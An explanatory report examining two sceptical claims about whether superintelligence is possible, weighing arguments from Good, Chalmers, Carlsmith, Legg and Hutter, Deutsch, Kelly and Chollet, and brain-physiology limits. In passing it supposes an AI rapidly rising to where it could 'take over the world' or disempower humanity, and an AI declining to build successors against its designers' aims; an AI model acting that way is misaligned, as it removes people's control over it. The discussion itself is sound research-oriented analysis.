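# Is superintelligence possible? Two sceptical claims and how to judge them

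## What the two claims say

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. Such a mind could be biological or artificial, but most writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence, because computer programs are far easier to enlarge, copy and edit than brains. Much of the worry about advanced AI assumes that superintelligence is possible, and the usual disputes are about when it might arrive and whether humans could control it. Some people doubt that assumption. They may think that humans are already near the limit of what any mind could be, or they may accept that intelligence can exceed the human range but think that it starts to undermine itself somewhere well above that range.

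The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could outdo humans in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which he called speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the distinction. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at work that splits into parallel parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Pablo and Leo add in *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, that it must also be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

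### Good's argument and the word "foom"

The best-known route to superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention humanity would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a proviso quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*

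Good's reasoning is conditional. He starts by assuming a machine that already far surpasses the best humans, then works out what it would do. Someone who thinks no such machine is possible can accept every later step, so the argument needs a further step that explains how we get from here to the first ultraintelligent machine.

The word "foom" is associated with a later debate. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their blog about whether generally intelligent AI systems could improve their own capabilities very quickly. Their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's case as follows. A machine can rewrite its source code and redesign its hardware, whereas people change themselves mostly by thinking new thoughts. The machine improves faster as it gets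 smarter. A system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, however far behind it starts, so in a few days a single computer could go from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

Yudkowsky restated the point in terms of feedback. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed v, the distance covered after time t is x = vt, which is a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, then dx/dt = kx, and the solution is an exponential, x = x₀e^(kt). Yudkowsky thought that if an AI put much of its output back into its own ability to improve, its curve would be flat below some threshold and "FOOM" above it. In this report, foom means a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, with AI systems doing the work of improving AI.

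Hanson's main counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in the 1960s and explicitly planned to use better tools to make better tools. The team did not come close to outpacing the rest of the economy. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. His objection concerns pace and how far one small team could get ahead of everyone else, and it does not require that humans be near a maximum. Later critics have mostly focused on speed too. For example, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues against a rise of orders of magnitude within days or hours. "Foom-scepticism" therefore usually means doubt about speed, and the strong and weak versions below are not standard usage.

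### The two claims as propositions

- The near-maximum claim (strong foom-scepticism): no possible mind is much more intelligent than humans, because humans are already close to the maximum.
- The instability claim (weak foom-scepticism): minds more intelligent than any human are possible, but intelligence far above the human range undermines itself or becomes chaotic, so that no mind goes on functioning at that level.

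"Possible" here means possible under the laws of physics, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. The near-maximum claim is therefore about every mind that could exist, and a single counterexample would refute it. The word "much" in the claim allows for an AI system slightly better than the best human. Studying human brains alone can't establish the claim, because minds made of something else might not share the same limits.

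The instability claim is easier to reconcile with whatever AI systems do next, because if a system outperforms every human and works well, the sceptic can reply that instability starts at a higher level of intelligence. The claim is therefore hard to test unless its defender names a mechanism by which intelligence would undermine itself and says roughly at what level this would begin. The level matters because a breakdown at a thousand times human ability would be compatible with almost everything people hope or fear from superintelligence.

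The two claims cannot both be true. The near-maximum claim holds that minds far above ours are impossible, while the instability claim holds that they can come into existence but cannot last or cannot work. Both are false if a stable mind far above the human range is possible. The labels "strong" and "weak" are a little misleading, because in logic a strong claim normally entails the weak one. Both claims do imply that there can be no lasting, working superintelligence. A mind far above humans that lasted an hour would refute the near-maximum claim but not count against the instability claim, whereas one that worked for decades would count heavily against both.

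Whether the instability claim makes sense depends on what "intelligence" means. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, judged by a system's outputs. On that definition, a mind that has collapsed into incoherence is not very intelligent, so the instability claim becomes a claim that intelligence has a ceiling some way above humans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and expressly sets aside broader notions such as achieving objectives. The instability claim needs something like Carlsmith's sense, in which a mind could in principle be better than us at each of those activities and still fail to get anything done because its parts work against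 one another.

The near-maximum claim is also ambiguous, because superintelligence could take different forms. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that merely runs faster is no more intelligent. A sceptic who adopts this convention could hold that no mind will ever think much better than the best human and still expect minds that think vastly faster. Speed might even compound without any gain in quality. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' own working time. Once the designers are human-level AI systems, each doubling also doubles the pace of their work, so the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … sums to four years, after which speed would be infinite. Chalmers says physical limits would stop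 the process well short of that, but a group of human-quality minds running thousands of times faster than ours would still be formidable. A near-maximum claim about quality alone does not rule out such a group. Ruling out superintelligence altogether is much harder, because the claim's defender has to argue that neither speed nor numbers could add up to a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans.

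### Two neighbouring doubts

Either claim is easily confused with growth scepticism, the view that superintelligence may be possible but that AI will not improve itself quickly enough for a foom. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala asks separately how much more capable than humans AI could become and how easily it could acquire that capability. The near-maximum claim answers the first question, and growth scepticism answers the second. Vinding is a clear example of a growth sceptic. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he grants that computers already perform feats no human could match and that engineers depend on them to design new tools, but he observes that the result has been continued growth and hardly an abrupt explosion.

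An example from Chalmers shows how the two claims can look alike from outside. Suppose that one generation of AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor, the next gains only 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Multiplied together (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …), these gains level off roughly 21 per cent above the starting point. An observer might conclude that intelligence had reached its limit when only one method of improving it had. A different method, or simply more hardware, might go further. Chalmers also mentions that humans might sit on a local maximum, a point from which no easy path leads to greater intelligence, or that our ability to build minds might give out at just the human level. Neither possibility amounts to the near-maximum claim, because in both cases better minds could exist but would be hard to reach.

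The other neighbouring view is that machines cannot reach even human level. Chalmers lists several versions. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computational machine could emulate human thought. These arguments are about machines and put no limit on what a better brain could do. Someone who holds the near-maximum claim, however, can accept that AI will match the best human at everything.

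### The case that both claims must answer

Chalmers supplies the step that Good left out. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one that surpasses the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that stands as far above the most intelligent human as that human stands above a mouse. (His AI++ is a more demanding standard than superintelligence in the sense used here.) The argument has three premises:

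1. Equivalence: people will create AI.
2. Extension: if there is AI, AI+ will follow.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow.

Chalmers allows centuries for the equivalence premise and decades for each of the others, and he qualifies all three with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of desire, or active prevention.

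He supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine we will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to do it too. Those who think machines cannot reach human level reject the argument at this premise, but those who hold the near-maximum or instability claim have no reason to.

The extension premise relies on the idea of an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Chalmers argues that an extendible method will produce AI, that we will soon be able to extend it, and that extending it will give us AI+. The last two steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on whether the method that produces AI is extendible. He concedes that some methods are not. Human reproduction produces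 human-level minds, but nobody knows how to improve it so that it reliably produces geniuses. Brain emulation may have the same defect, since making a copy of a brain more faithful does not make it more intelligent than the original. But programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution have all been open to improvement, and even an emulated brain would help in the search for an extendible method.

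A person who believes that humans are exactly at the maximum has to reject this step. On that view, engineers could keep making the learning algorithm faster and more efficient, but it could not produce greater intelligence. Chalmers anticipated this reply, describing it as the suggestion that we lie at "a limit point in intelligence space". He answers that the suggestion has little plausibility to begin with, and that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently arrived at or near an upper bound. This argument relies on such a coincidence being unlikely, so it does not prove that the limit lies elsewhere. But Chalmers is right to put the burden on people who make the near-maximum claim, because they need to explain why the limit for all minds should fall where one species of primate happens to be.

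The more cautious version of the near-maximum claim, that humans are close to the maximum but not at it, is compatible with AI+. Its defender rejects the amplification premise instead. Chalmers derives that premise by induction. If each AI can create a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount, enough generations will reach AI++. Chalmers himself identifies the weak point as the assumption that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. An upper limit just above the human range would make that assumption fail after a step or two. Growth sceptics also reject the assumption, but because they expect diminishing returns.

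The instability claim fits Chalmers's argument less neatly. Its holders accept equivalence and extension, and they may reject amplification on the ground that minds above a certain level lose the ability to design anything. But they could also treat the breakdown as a defeater. Chalmers's conclusion, which holds only absent defeaters, would then survive, but a defeater would always be present. They could even agree that AI++ will exist, and add that it will not exist for long. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. An AI+ might decline to build successors because people designed it that way, or because it saw that successors were not in its interests. In both cases the AI+ is acting sensibly on its goals, whereas the instability claim requires a mind that can no longer do so.

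Carlsmith's argument does not depend on self-improvement at all. He writes that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", and his reasons come down to these steps:

1. Human thinking, even in groups and with the help of technology, depends centrally on the brain.
2. The brain works under specific constraints on its number of cells, energy supply, communication speed, signalling frequency, memory, reliability of parts and bandwidth for input and output.
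3. Some or all of these constraints do not apply to other possible minds.
4. Minds free of them could very likely learn, reason and solve problems much better than humans can.

The near-maximum claim is incompatible with step 4. Its defender can grant that a computer need not fit inside a skull but maintain that the extra room adds almost nothing. Carlsmith presents step 4 as very likely rather than deriving it from the other steps. He supports it with the spread of ability among humans and across species, and with the tasks on which AI systems had already approached or exceeded people by 2021. This is reasonable evidence that more is possible, but it does not show how much more. A holder of the instability claim can accept step 4 for minds moderately more capable than ours and deny that the gains continue, perhaps because some of the brain's constraints also help to keep a mind stable. They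 would then need to explain which constraints do this.

### What a judge has to settle

The order of the questions matters, since some answers make later questions idle.

1. What would a maximum of intelligence be? A ceiling might belong to a single task, to brains or to all minds, and only a ceiling on all minds would make the near-maximum claim true.
2. Is the human brain near a physical or evolutionary limit? If brains themselves have plenty of room for improvement, humans are not close to the maximum even for their own kind of hardware.
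3. Do real problems leave room for much better thinking, or do chance and missing information hold every mind to about the same results?
4. Have AI systems already passed the best humans, and if so by how much and in how many domains?
5. If minds far above humans are possible, by what mechanism would their intelligence undermine itself?
6. Do existing AI systems behave less coherently, in the sense that their actions less consistently serve the same goals, as they become more capable?
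7. Would self-improvement carry AI up to whatever limit there is, or stall below it?
8. Does the ceiling or the point of breakdown lie below the level of capability at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they acted to do so?

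## What a maximum of intelligence would be

A maximum is easy to define when the task is small enough. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a right guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. No possible mind can do better in the long run, and a child can learn this policy, so humans have already reached the maximum for this game.

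Nobody disputes ceilings like that one. But the near-maximum claim is about intelligence in general, so it needs a scale that covers all of intelligence, has a top, and lets us place humans on it. The best-known scales either have a top or let us place humans on them, but not both.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

After comparing dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter settled on the idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the idea into a formula:

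Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and picks the next action. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that fixes how likely each observation and each reward is, given the history so far. The coin game is one example.
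- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
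- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, the agent's "universal intelligence".

To calculate the score, we take the reward the agent can expect in each possible environment, multiply it by that environment's weight, and add up the results. The score favours agents that do well across many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, would score very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter point out that a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

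The weights represent Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that intelligence includes using the razor, so they want agents that follow it to do well on average.

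The formula has a highest possible score, and a theoretical agent called AIXI attains it. AIXI begins by treating every environment in E as a candidate for the one it is in, and it uses the simplicity weights as starting probabilities. As observations come in, it shifts probability towards the environments that predicted them. At each step it considers every way the future could go and picks the action with the greatest expected total reward. Apart from a constant factor, Υ is just the reward an agent can expect if a lottery with those same weights chooses its environment. An agent that always maximises this expectation gets the highest Υ, more or less by definition. (AIXI can still lose in a particular environment. A chess program arrives knowing the rules of chess, whereas AIXI has to spend some games learning them.)

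So there is a maximum of intelligence on this scale. This probably gives little support to the claim that humans are near it, because the maximum comes from the way the scale is built.

 

The total reward in each environment cannot exceed 1, so the score has an upper limit. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived Υ from Hutter's earlier ranking of agents, which he constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI.

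AIXI is also physically impossible. No computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, and even if one could, the sums over all possible futures would be too large to compute. The near-maximum claim is about minds that physics allows, so the relevant maximum is the score of the best physically possible agent. That score must be lower than AIXI's, but nobody has worked out how much lower.

Thinking speed does not affect Υ. In the formula, the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits for each move. An agent that takes a century over each move therefore gets the same Υ as one that makes the same moves in a microsecond.

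### Where humans fall on it

Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments, where people should spot the pattern and exploit it, but did not know how well they would do in complex ones. Because much of the brain deals with input from human sense organs, Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person's universal intelligence might be unimpressive compared with that of some learning algorithms.

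Hutter (2012) returned to the question in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a reply to Chalmers, and considered two possibilities. Humans might be so far below the maximum that progress beyond us would look like an explosion even though it has a limit. Or we might already be close to the maximum, in which case AI systems with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensibly so. In support of the second possibility, he observed that behaviour people used to call irrational often turns out to be rational once we identify the goal behind it, so perhaps humans are already near-optimal at achieving their goals. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either," he wrote. He doubted it mostly because of how humans compare with other animals. Humans outdo dogs, and dogs outdo worms, in ways that are not just a matter of speed, and he knew of no good argument that this progression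 should stop with us, even among biological minds.

This answer is an informed guess, not a measurement. Measurement is difficult because K is incomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that one can compute Υ only asymptotically, approaching the true value without ever knowing it exactly, which makes a practical test hard to build.

Even if someone built a good approximation of Υ and found that humans score close to the best possible agent, two minds with similar scores might still differ enormously at physics or military strategy. This is because Υ gives complicated tasks very little weight. If the rules of chess take 20 bits more to describe than those of the coin game, chess counts for about a millionth as much, since 2^20 is roughly a million. A mind could go from hopeless to perfect at any one complicated task and its score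 would hardly change.

The weights also depend on the reference computer, because switching to another can add a fixed number of bits to a program's length. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable machines, but even ten bits would change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Others reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but finds the appeal to Occam's razor unconvincing. Without the razor, we need different weights, which will change the distance between humans and the maximum.

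### IQ and Elo ratings

Most people who talk about a scale of intelligence probably have IQ in mind. The original intelligence quotient was a child's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests compare people with their peers instead, and testers fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. As Legg and Hutter stress, an IQ therefore always measures how someone performs relative to a group.

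IQ ranks people against each other, so it cannot define a maximum of intelligence. If everyone became twice as good at reasoning overnight, the average IQ would still be 100 once the tests were recalibrated. On an ideal bell curve, the top person out of eight billion would have an IQ of about 195. That figure depends only on the size of the population, so it would be the same whether or not that person was near the limit for any possible mind. An "IQ of 10,000" would be 660 standard deviations above the mean, which is meaningless without a population to compare against.

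The raw score on the test has a maximum, but only because the test runs out of questions. Giving the test to machines raises another problem. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that language models already score above the human average. In people, skill at such puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities, but we cannot assume that a correlation within one species also holds for a program.

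Chess ratings are more useful. The physicist Arpad Elo designed them to predict results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, and a draw counts as half a win, then A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. It is 0.5 for equally rated players and 10/11, or about 0.91, for a player rated 400 points above the opponent. Conversely, a player who scores an average of E against an opponent is rated 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)) points higher.

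Suppose two chess programs each play a thousand games against the same opponent, and the first scores 99 per cent and the second 99.9 per cent. Both scores are close to the maximum and less than one percentage point apart, but the first program dropped ten of the thousand available points and the second dropped only one. By the formula, the first is 798 rating points ahead of the opponent and the second is 1,200 ahead, so the second should score about 91 per cent against the first.

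| Score against the opponent | Points dropped per 1,000 games | Elo lead | 1/(1 − score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 382 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 798 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The last column uses a conversion that Hutter discusses. He imagines a chess program whose intelligence I approaches a perfect 1, and notes that 1/(1 − I) then goes to infinity, though the conversion changes only how we score the program. He thinks the original scale is more natural, since a program at 0.501 seems only slightly better than one at 0.5.

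I am not sure there is a single right answer here, and it seems better to ask what errors cost.

Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent hardly matters for a single decision, but it matters a lot when a project needs a thousand steps in a row and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish such a project about once in 23,000 attempts, while an agent at 99.9 per cent will finish more than a third of the time. Hutter himself allows that a minute advantage might decide who survives in a society of near-perfect agents. He compares this to races that athletes win by a split second, though he admits the comparison is weak.

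So a sceptic who reports that humans achieve 99 per cent of what is possible at some task has not shown that humans are close to the maximum in any sense that matters. Elo ratings avoid this false impression of closeness, but the Elo scale has no maximum. A game with a perfect strategy does have a maximum level of play, but we can't calculate its rating from the Elo formula alone.

### Deutsch's argument that there is no higher kind of mind

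The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, avoids these problems by comparing what minds can understand in principle instead of scoring them. He argues that on this measure humans have no superiors. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) responds to the worry that AI systems might think so well that humans would be like insects to them. The argument is roughly as follows.

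1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can reproduce the computations of any other computer, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. So human brains can think anything that an AI can think, subject only to limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can remove those limits for humans just as it can for AI.

The second step draws on the Church–Turing thesis from the 1930s, which holds that a simple abstract device, the Turing machine, can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can. Deutsch relies on a stronger version about physics. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he describes the universality of computation as a deep property of the laws of physics, which entails that a computer could in principle emulate the behaviour of any physical object in as much detail as we like. If he is right, no brain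 or machine can do a kind of computation that other universal computers can't.

This is a serious argument, and most people who believe in superintelligence accept the first two steps, but its implications for understanding are less clear. Hutter reports estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 arithmetical operations per second. A person with pencil and paper, doing one operation per second, could in principle emulate a brain, though emulating one second of its activity would take at least 32 million years. They could carry out every step of the other brain's thought without understanding any of it.

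Deutsch knows that universal hardware is not enough. In *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, Patel asked why AI systems would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans, and Deutsch's answer addressed both hardware and software. The software question is whether there are ideas that humans could never grasp, however much hardware they added. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that there are, because a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory and we may be equally unable to understand some other part of reality.

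Deutsch answers Rees in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that a user copied into the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if the missing capacity is only speed and memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no amount of computing could supply it, he says, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

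The second half of this dilemma needs more argument, because an explanation might exist and still be too large or intricate for a human mind to hold. Some people replying in the same thread make this objection. One compares it to explaining to a child in kindergarten how group theory bears on semiconductor physics. The child could learn to perform each operation on the symbols, but would not know why, and could not rebuild the idea after forgetting it. Deutsch would presumably answer that a child can grow up and an adult can add memory. That may be true, but then the claim is about what humans could become.

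He also needs the premise that the ability to explain is all or nothing, so that a mind can explain either everything explicable or nothing at all. In the passages from his book, he presents this as a guess. He says intermediate levels are conceivable, but he knows of no good argument for them and "tentatively" assumes there are none.

Two of Deutsch's answers to Patel show how little his view rules out, even if he is right. Patel observed that more than a fifth of American adults fall into the lowest band of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn about quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, provided they acquired the culture that goes with it. He also guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. On this view, the ape already has adequate hardware, and the person who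 cannot total the slip has the same explanatory range as Deutsch. If minds that are equal in principle can show such very large differences in what they manage to do, there could be equally large differences above us.

### What speed and memory do to the argument

The argument sets aside speed and memory, but speed alone could make a large difference. Imagine a mind that works exactly as a human mind does, but a million times faster. It could explain only what a person could explain in principle, but it would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds and more than 900 years' thinking in an eight-hour day.

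Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, makes the same complaint about universality, even though he is a sceptic about superhuman AI. The equivalence of all computers, he writes, holds for machines with infinite memory and unlimited time, and no real machine has either. In the real world a difference in time can be a matter of life and death. Deutsch concedes part of this in the Patel interview, where he says that speed determines which instances of some problems anyone could solve within the age of the universe. (His example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities.)

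His main response is the fifth step, that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that we can expand the speed and memory of human brains so easily, and he seems right, since nobody knows how to make a living brain run a million times faster. But if we learn how, augmented humans will far outdo the best humans of today, and they will be the first superintelligences. The response therefore does not support the near-maximum claim, which covers augmented humans along with every other possible mind.

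A sceptic can still reply that speed is not intelligence, and Hutter has some sympathy with this. He notes that a faster agent in an unchanged world gets less new information per thought, so further reflection may stop helping. He also notes that a dog that thought a million times faster would presumably still not prove theorems. However, the fast mind in the example is human and can prove theorems. Whether we call it more intelligent is a choice about words, but it would count as a superintelligence if the extra thinking led to much better results in virtually all cognitive domains.

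### Intelligence without a single scale

Kelly thinks it is a mistake to look for a scale of intelligence. He asks us to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale by intelligence, but we have no measurement for doing this. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could, but it is bad at most of the things humans are good at. Minds differ in many kinds of thinking, so on his view "smarter than humans" does not mean anything.

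He then asks why humans couldn't be at the maximum. He reasons that every physical quantity we know of is finite, so intelligence should be finite too, and that nobody has shown the limit is far away. It is plausible that intelligence is finite, but a finite limit could still be far above us. The speed of light is finite, and it is about 200 million times walking pace. The lack of evidence about where the limit lies is a fair challenge to anyone who is certain that there is a lot of room above us, but equally to anyone who is certain that there isn't. His argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. If intelligence has no single dimension, then there is no single limit for humans to be at, and Kelly himself says that calculators and search engines already exceed us on some dimensions.

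Philosophers have since made the first half of his case more carefully. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence is an ability to achieve many goals in many environments, much as Legg and Hutter do, but they deny that there is a non-arbitrary way to add up the results. One model might score a system's intelligence at 3.56 while another, about as plausible, scores it quite differently, as in the disagreement over Occam's razor.

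Even without a single scale of intelligence, we can sometimes say that one mind is more intelligent than another. Suppose there are only two abilities, and the best human scores 10 on each. A mind that scores 30 and 5 is ahead of that human if the abilities count equally (17.5 against 10), but behind if the second counts for nine-tenths of the total (7.5 against 10). A mind that scores 20 on both is ahead whatever weights we give the abilities. Superintelligence is close to this second case, because it requires a large lead in virtually all domains.

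Kelly also replies that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist, and no single entity will do everything we do better than we do. Trade-offs are real when resources are fixed, but they matter much less when a designer can add resources, or when a general mind can use a calculator for arithmetic and a chess program for chess. Humans are also generalists, so a general machine could do worse than every specialist machine at its specialty and still do better than every human.

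### Intelligence as an efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, offers the version of the near-maximum claim with the clearest idea of a maximum. In posts from March 2026, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, improving intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than building a tower higher. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work makes little difference. Chollet thinks smart individuals are not quite at the bound. He grants that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but says people can get most of these from external tools.

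In the reply *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Towell takes the conversion ratio to be the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. A highly efficient mind needs only a few examples before it can cope with something unfamiliar. It makes sense to speak of an optimum because no learner can extract more information from a set of examples than the set contains.

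Efficiency is only one factor in what a mind can achieve. A lorry's engine and a large ship's engine convert roughly similar shares of their fuel's energy into motion, but the ship's engine can deliver over a hundred times as much power. Likewise, if humans learn at 90 per cent of the best possible efficiency, a perfect learner would learn only about 11 per cent more than a human from each example. If it also took in a thousand times as many examples, they would give it a much larger advantage than its extra efficiency would.

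Chollet would reply that humans can make up the rest with tools. Towell disputes this, and his point about memory seems right. A notebook lets us store 500 variables, but we can still relate only a handful at a time, so we may miss patterns that involve all 500 at once. Noahpinion makes a similar objection about groups. People who work together have to reduce what they know to explanations that others can follow, whereas an AI system might find and use regularities too diffuse for anyone to explain. The blog calls these "cloud laws" and gives human language as a likely example. We can only speculate about how many others there are.

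Chollet's claim also depends on what counts as experience. Humans seem to learn quickly from few examples, but we are born with brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Our efficiency looks very high if we leave that history out, but may look poor if we count it as input. Towell adds that no learning method is best for every class of problem, so a learner can be optimal only relative to some set of problems. A human brain may be close to optimal for the problems our ancestors faced and far from optimal for others. Chollet's claim could well be true for some ways of filling in these details, but he would need to say which.

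### Which versions can be tested

The near-maximum claim is not well defined if it means that humans are close to the highest possible IQ, since IQ has no highest value apart from the one set by the size of the population. It is also not well defined on Kelly's view of intelligence, unless it means that humans are near the top on every dimension, and the squirrel is a counterexample to that.

The claim that humans have nearly the highest possible Υ is well defined once someone fixes the reference computer and compares only physically possible agents. Nobody can test the claim directly. Approximations of Υ could give some evidence about simple environments, though that is where evidence matters least.

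Deutsch's claim about explanatory range is reasonably clear but very hard to refute. A counterexample would be an explanation that no human could follow however much time and memory they had, and it is hard to see how we would recognise one. We don't need to settle this, because the claim could be true even if superintelligence existed.

We can test claims about efficiency on a small scale by giving people and machines examples of the same new task and seeing who needs fewer to learn it. For simple artificial tasks, we can also calculate how well the best possible learner would do and compare both with that. A suggestion of Hutter's could serve as a more general test. If there is an upper bound and humans are not far below it, then advanced minds differ from us mainly in speed and information, and we should be able to record what they do, play it back slowly and understand it. If we couldn't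 understand it, that would be evidence that they think better than we do, not just faster. The evidence would not be conclusive, since people often fail to follow reasoning only because it is badly explained.

The most useful version of the claim is that no possible mind can greatly outperform the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. This version does not need a single scale of intelligence. We can make it precise by listing the domains and saying how large a margin counts as great in each, using whatever unit suits it, such as Elo points for contests or error rates for long chains of reasoning. One system that exceeded the margins across the list would refute the claim. Systems that failed would not prove it, because a better design might succeed. Anyone who defends the claim should choose the domains and margins before the results come in. Otherwise they can answer each new success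 by a machine by finding a domain where it has not yet won, or by switching to a scale on which its lead looks small.

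## Is the human brain near a physical or evolutionary limit?

The most concrete argument for the near-maximum claim comes from biology. Brains need space, energy and wiring, and some neuroscientists think evolution has already made most of the gains available in all three. In the Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence*, Fox (2011) put the argument together from interviews with several of them.

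### Why brains are hard to improve

Enlarging a brain does little by itself to make it more powerful. A cow's brain is over 100 times larger than a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. Some of the extra tissue only controls a bigger body, and much of the rest is wiring between neurons.

Neurons send signals along thin fibres called axons. In a bigger brain the axons are longer, so signals arrive later unless they also travel faster. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but according to Fox, doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and raises the speed by only about 40 per cent. Speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of width (√2 is about 1.41), so an axon has to be four times as wide to be twice as fast.

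If a brain doubled in length, breadth and height but kept the same signal delays, each axon would have to be twice as long and four times as wide. It would fill 2 × 4² = 32 times the space, in a brain with only 8 times the volume. (Myelin, the fatty insulation around many long axons, gives more speed for a given width, so the real increase would be smaller.) Across species, larger brains have thicker axons, but not thick enough to cancel the extra delay, and neurons with similar jobs cluster into specialised areas that need few long connections. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, reports that the folding of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, also makes the brain smaller and faster than it would otherwise be. Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of the volume in bigger brains.

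The alternative is to keep the brain the same size and pack in smaller neurons with thinner axons, but this makes their signals noisier. Neurons produce electrical pulses with ion channels, tiny protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell membrane, and heat alone can knock a channel open. A thick axon has so many channels that one stray opening makes no difference, but in a very thin axon it can set off a false pulse. Stiffer channels would misfire less but take more energy to open.

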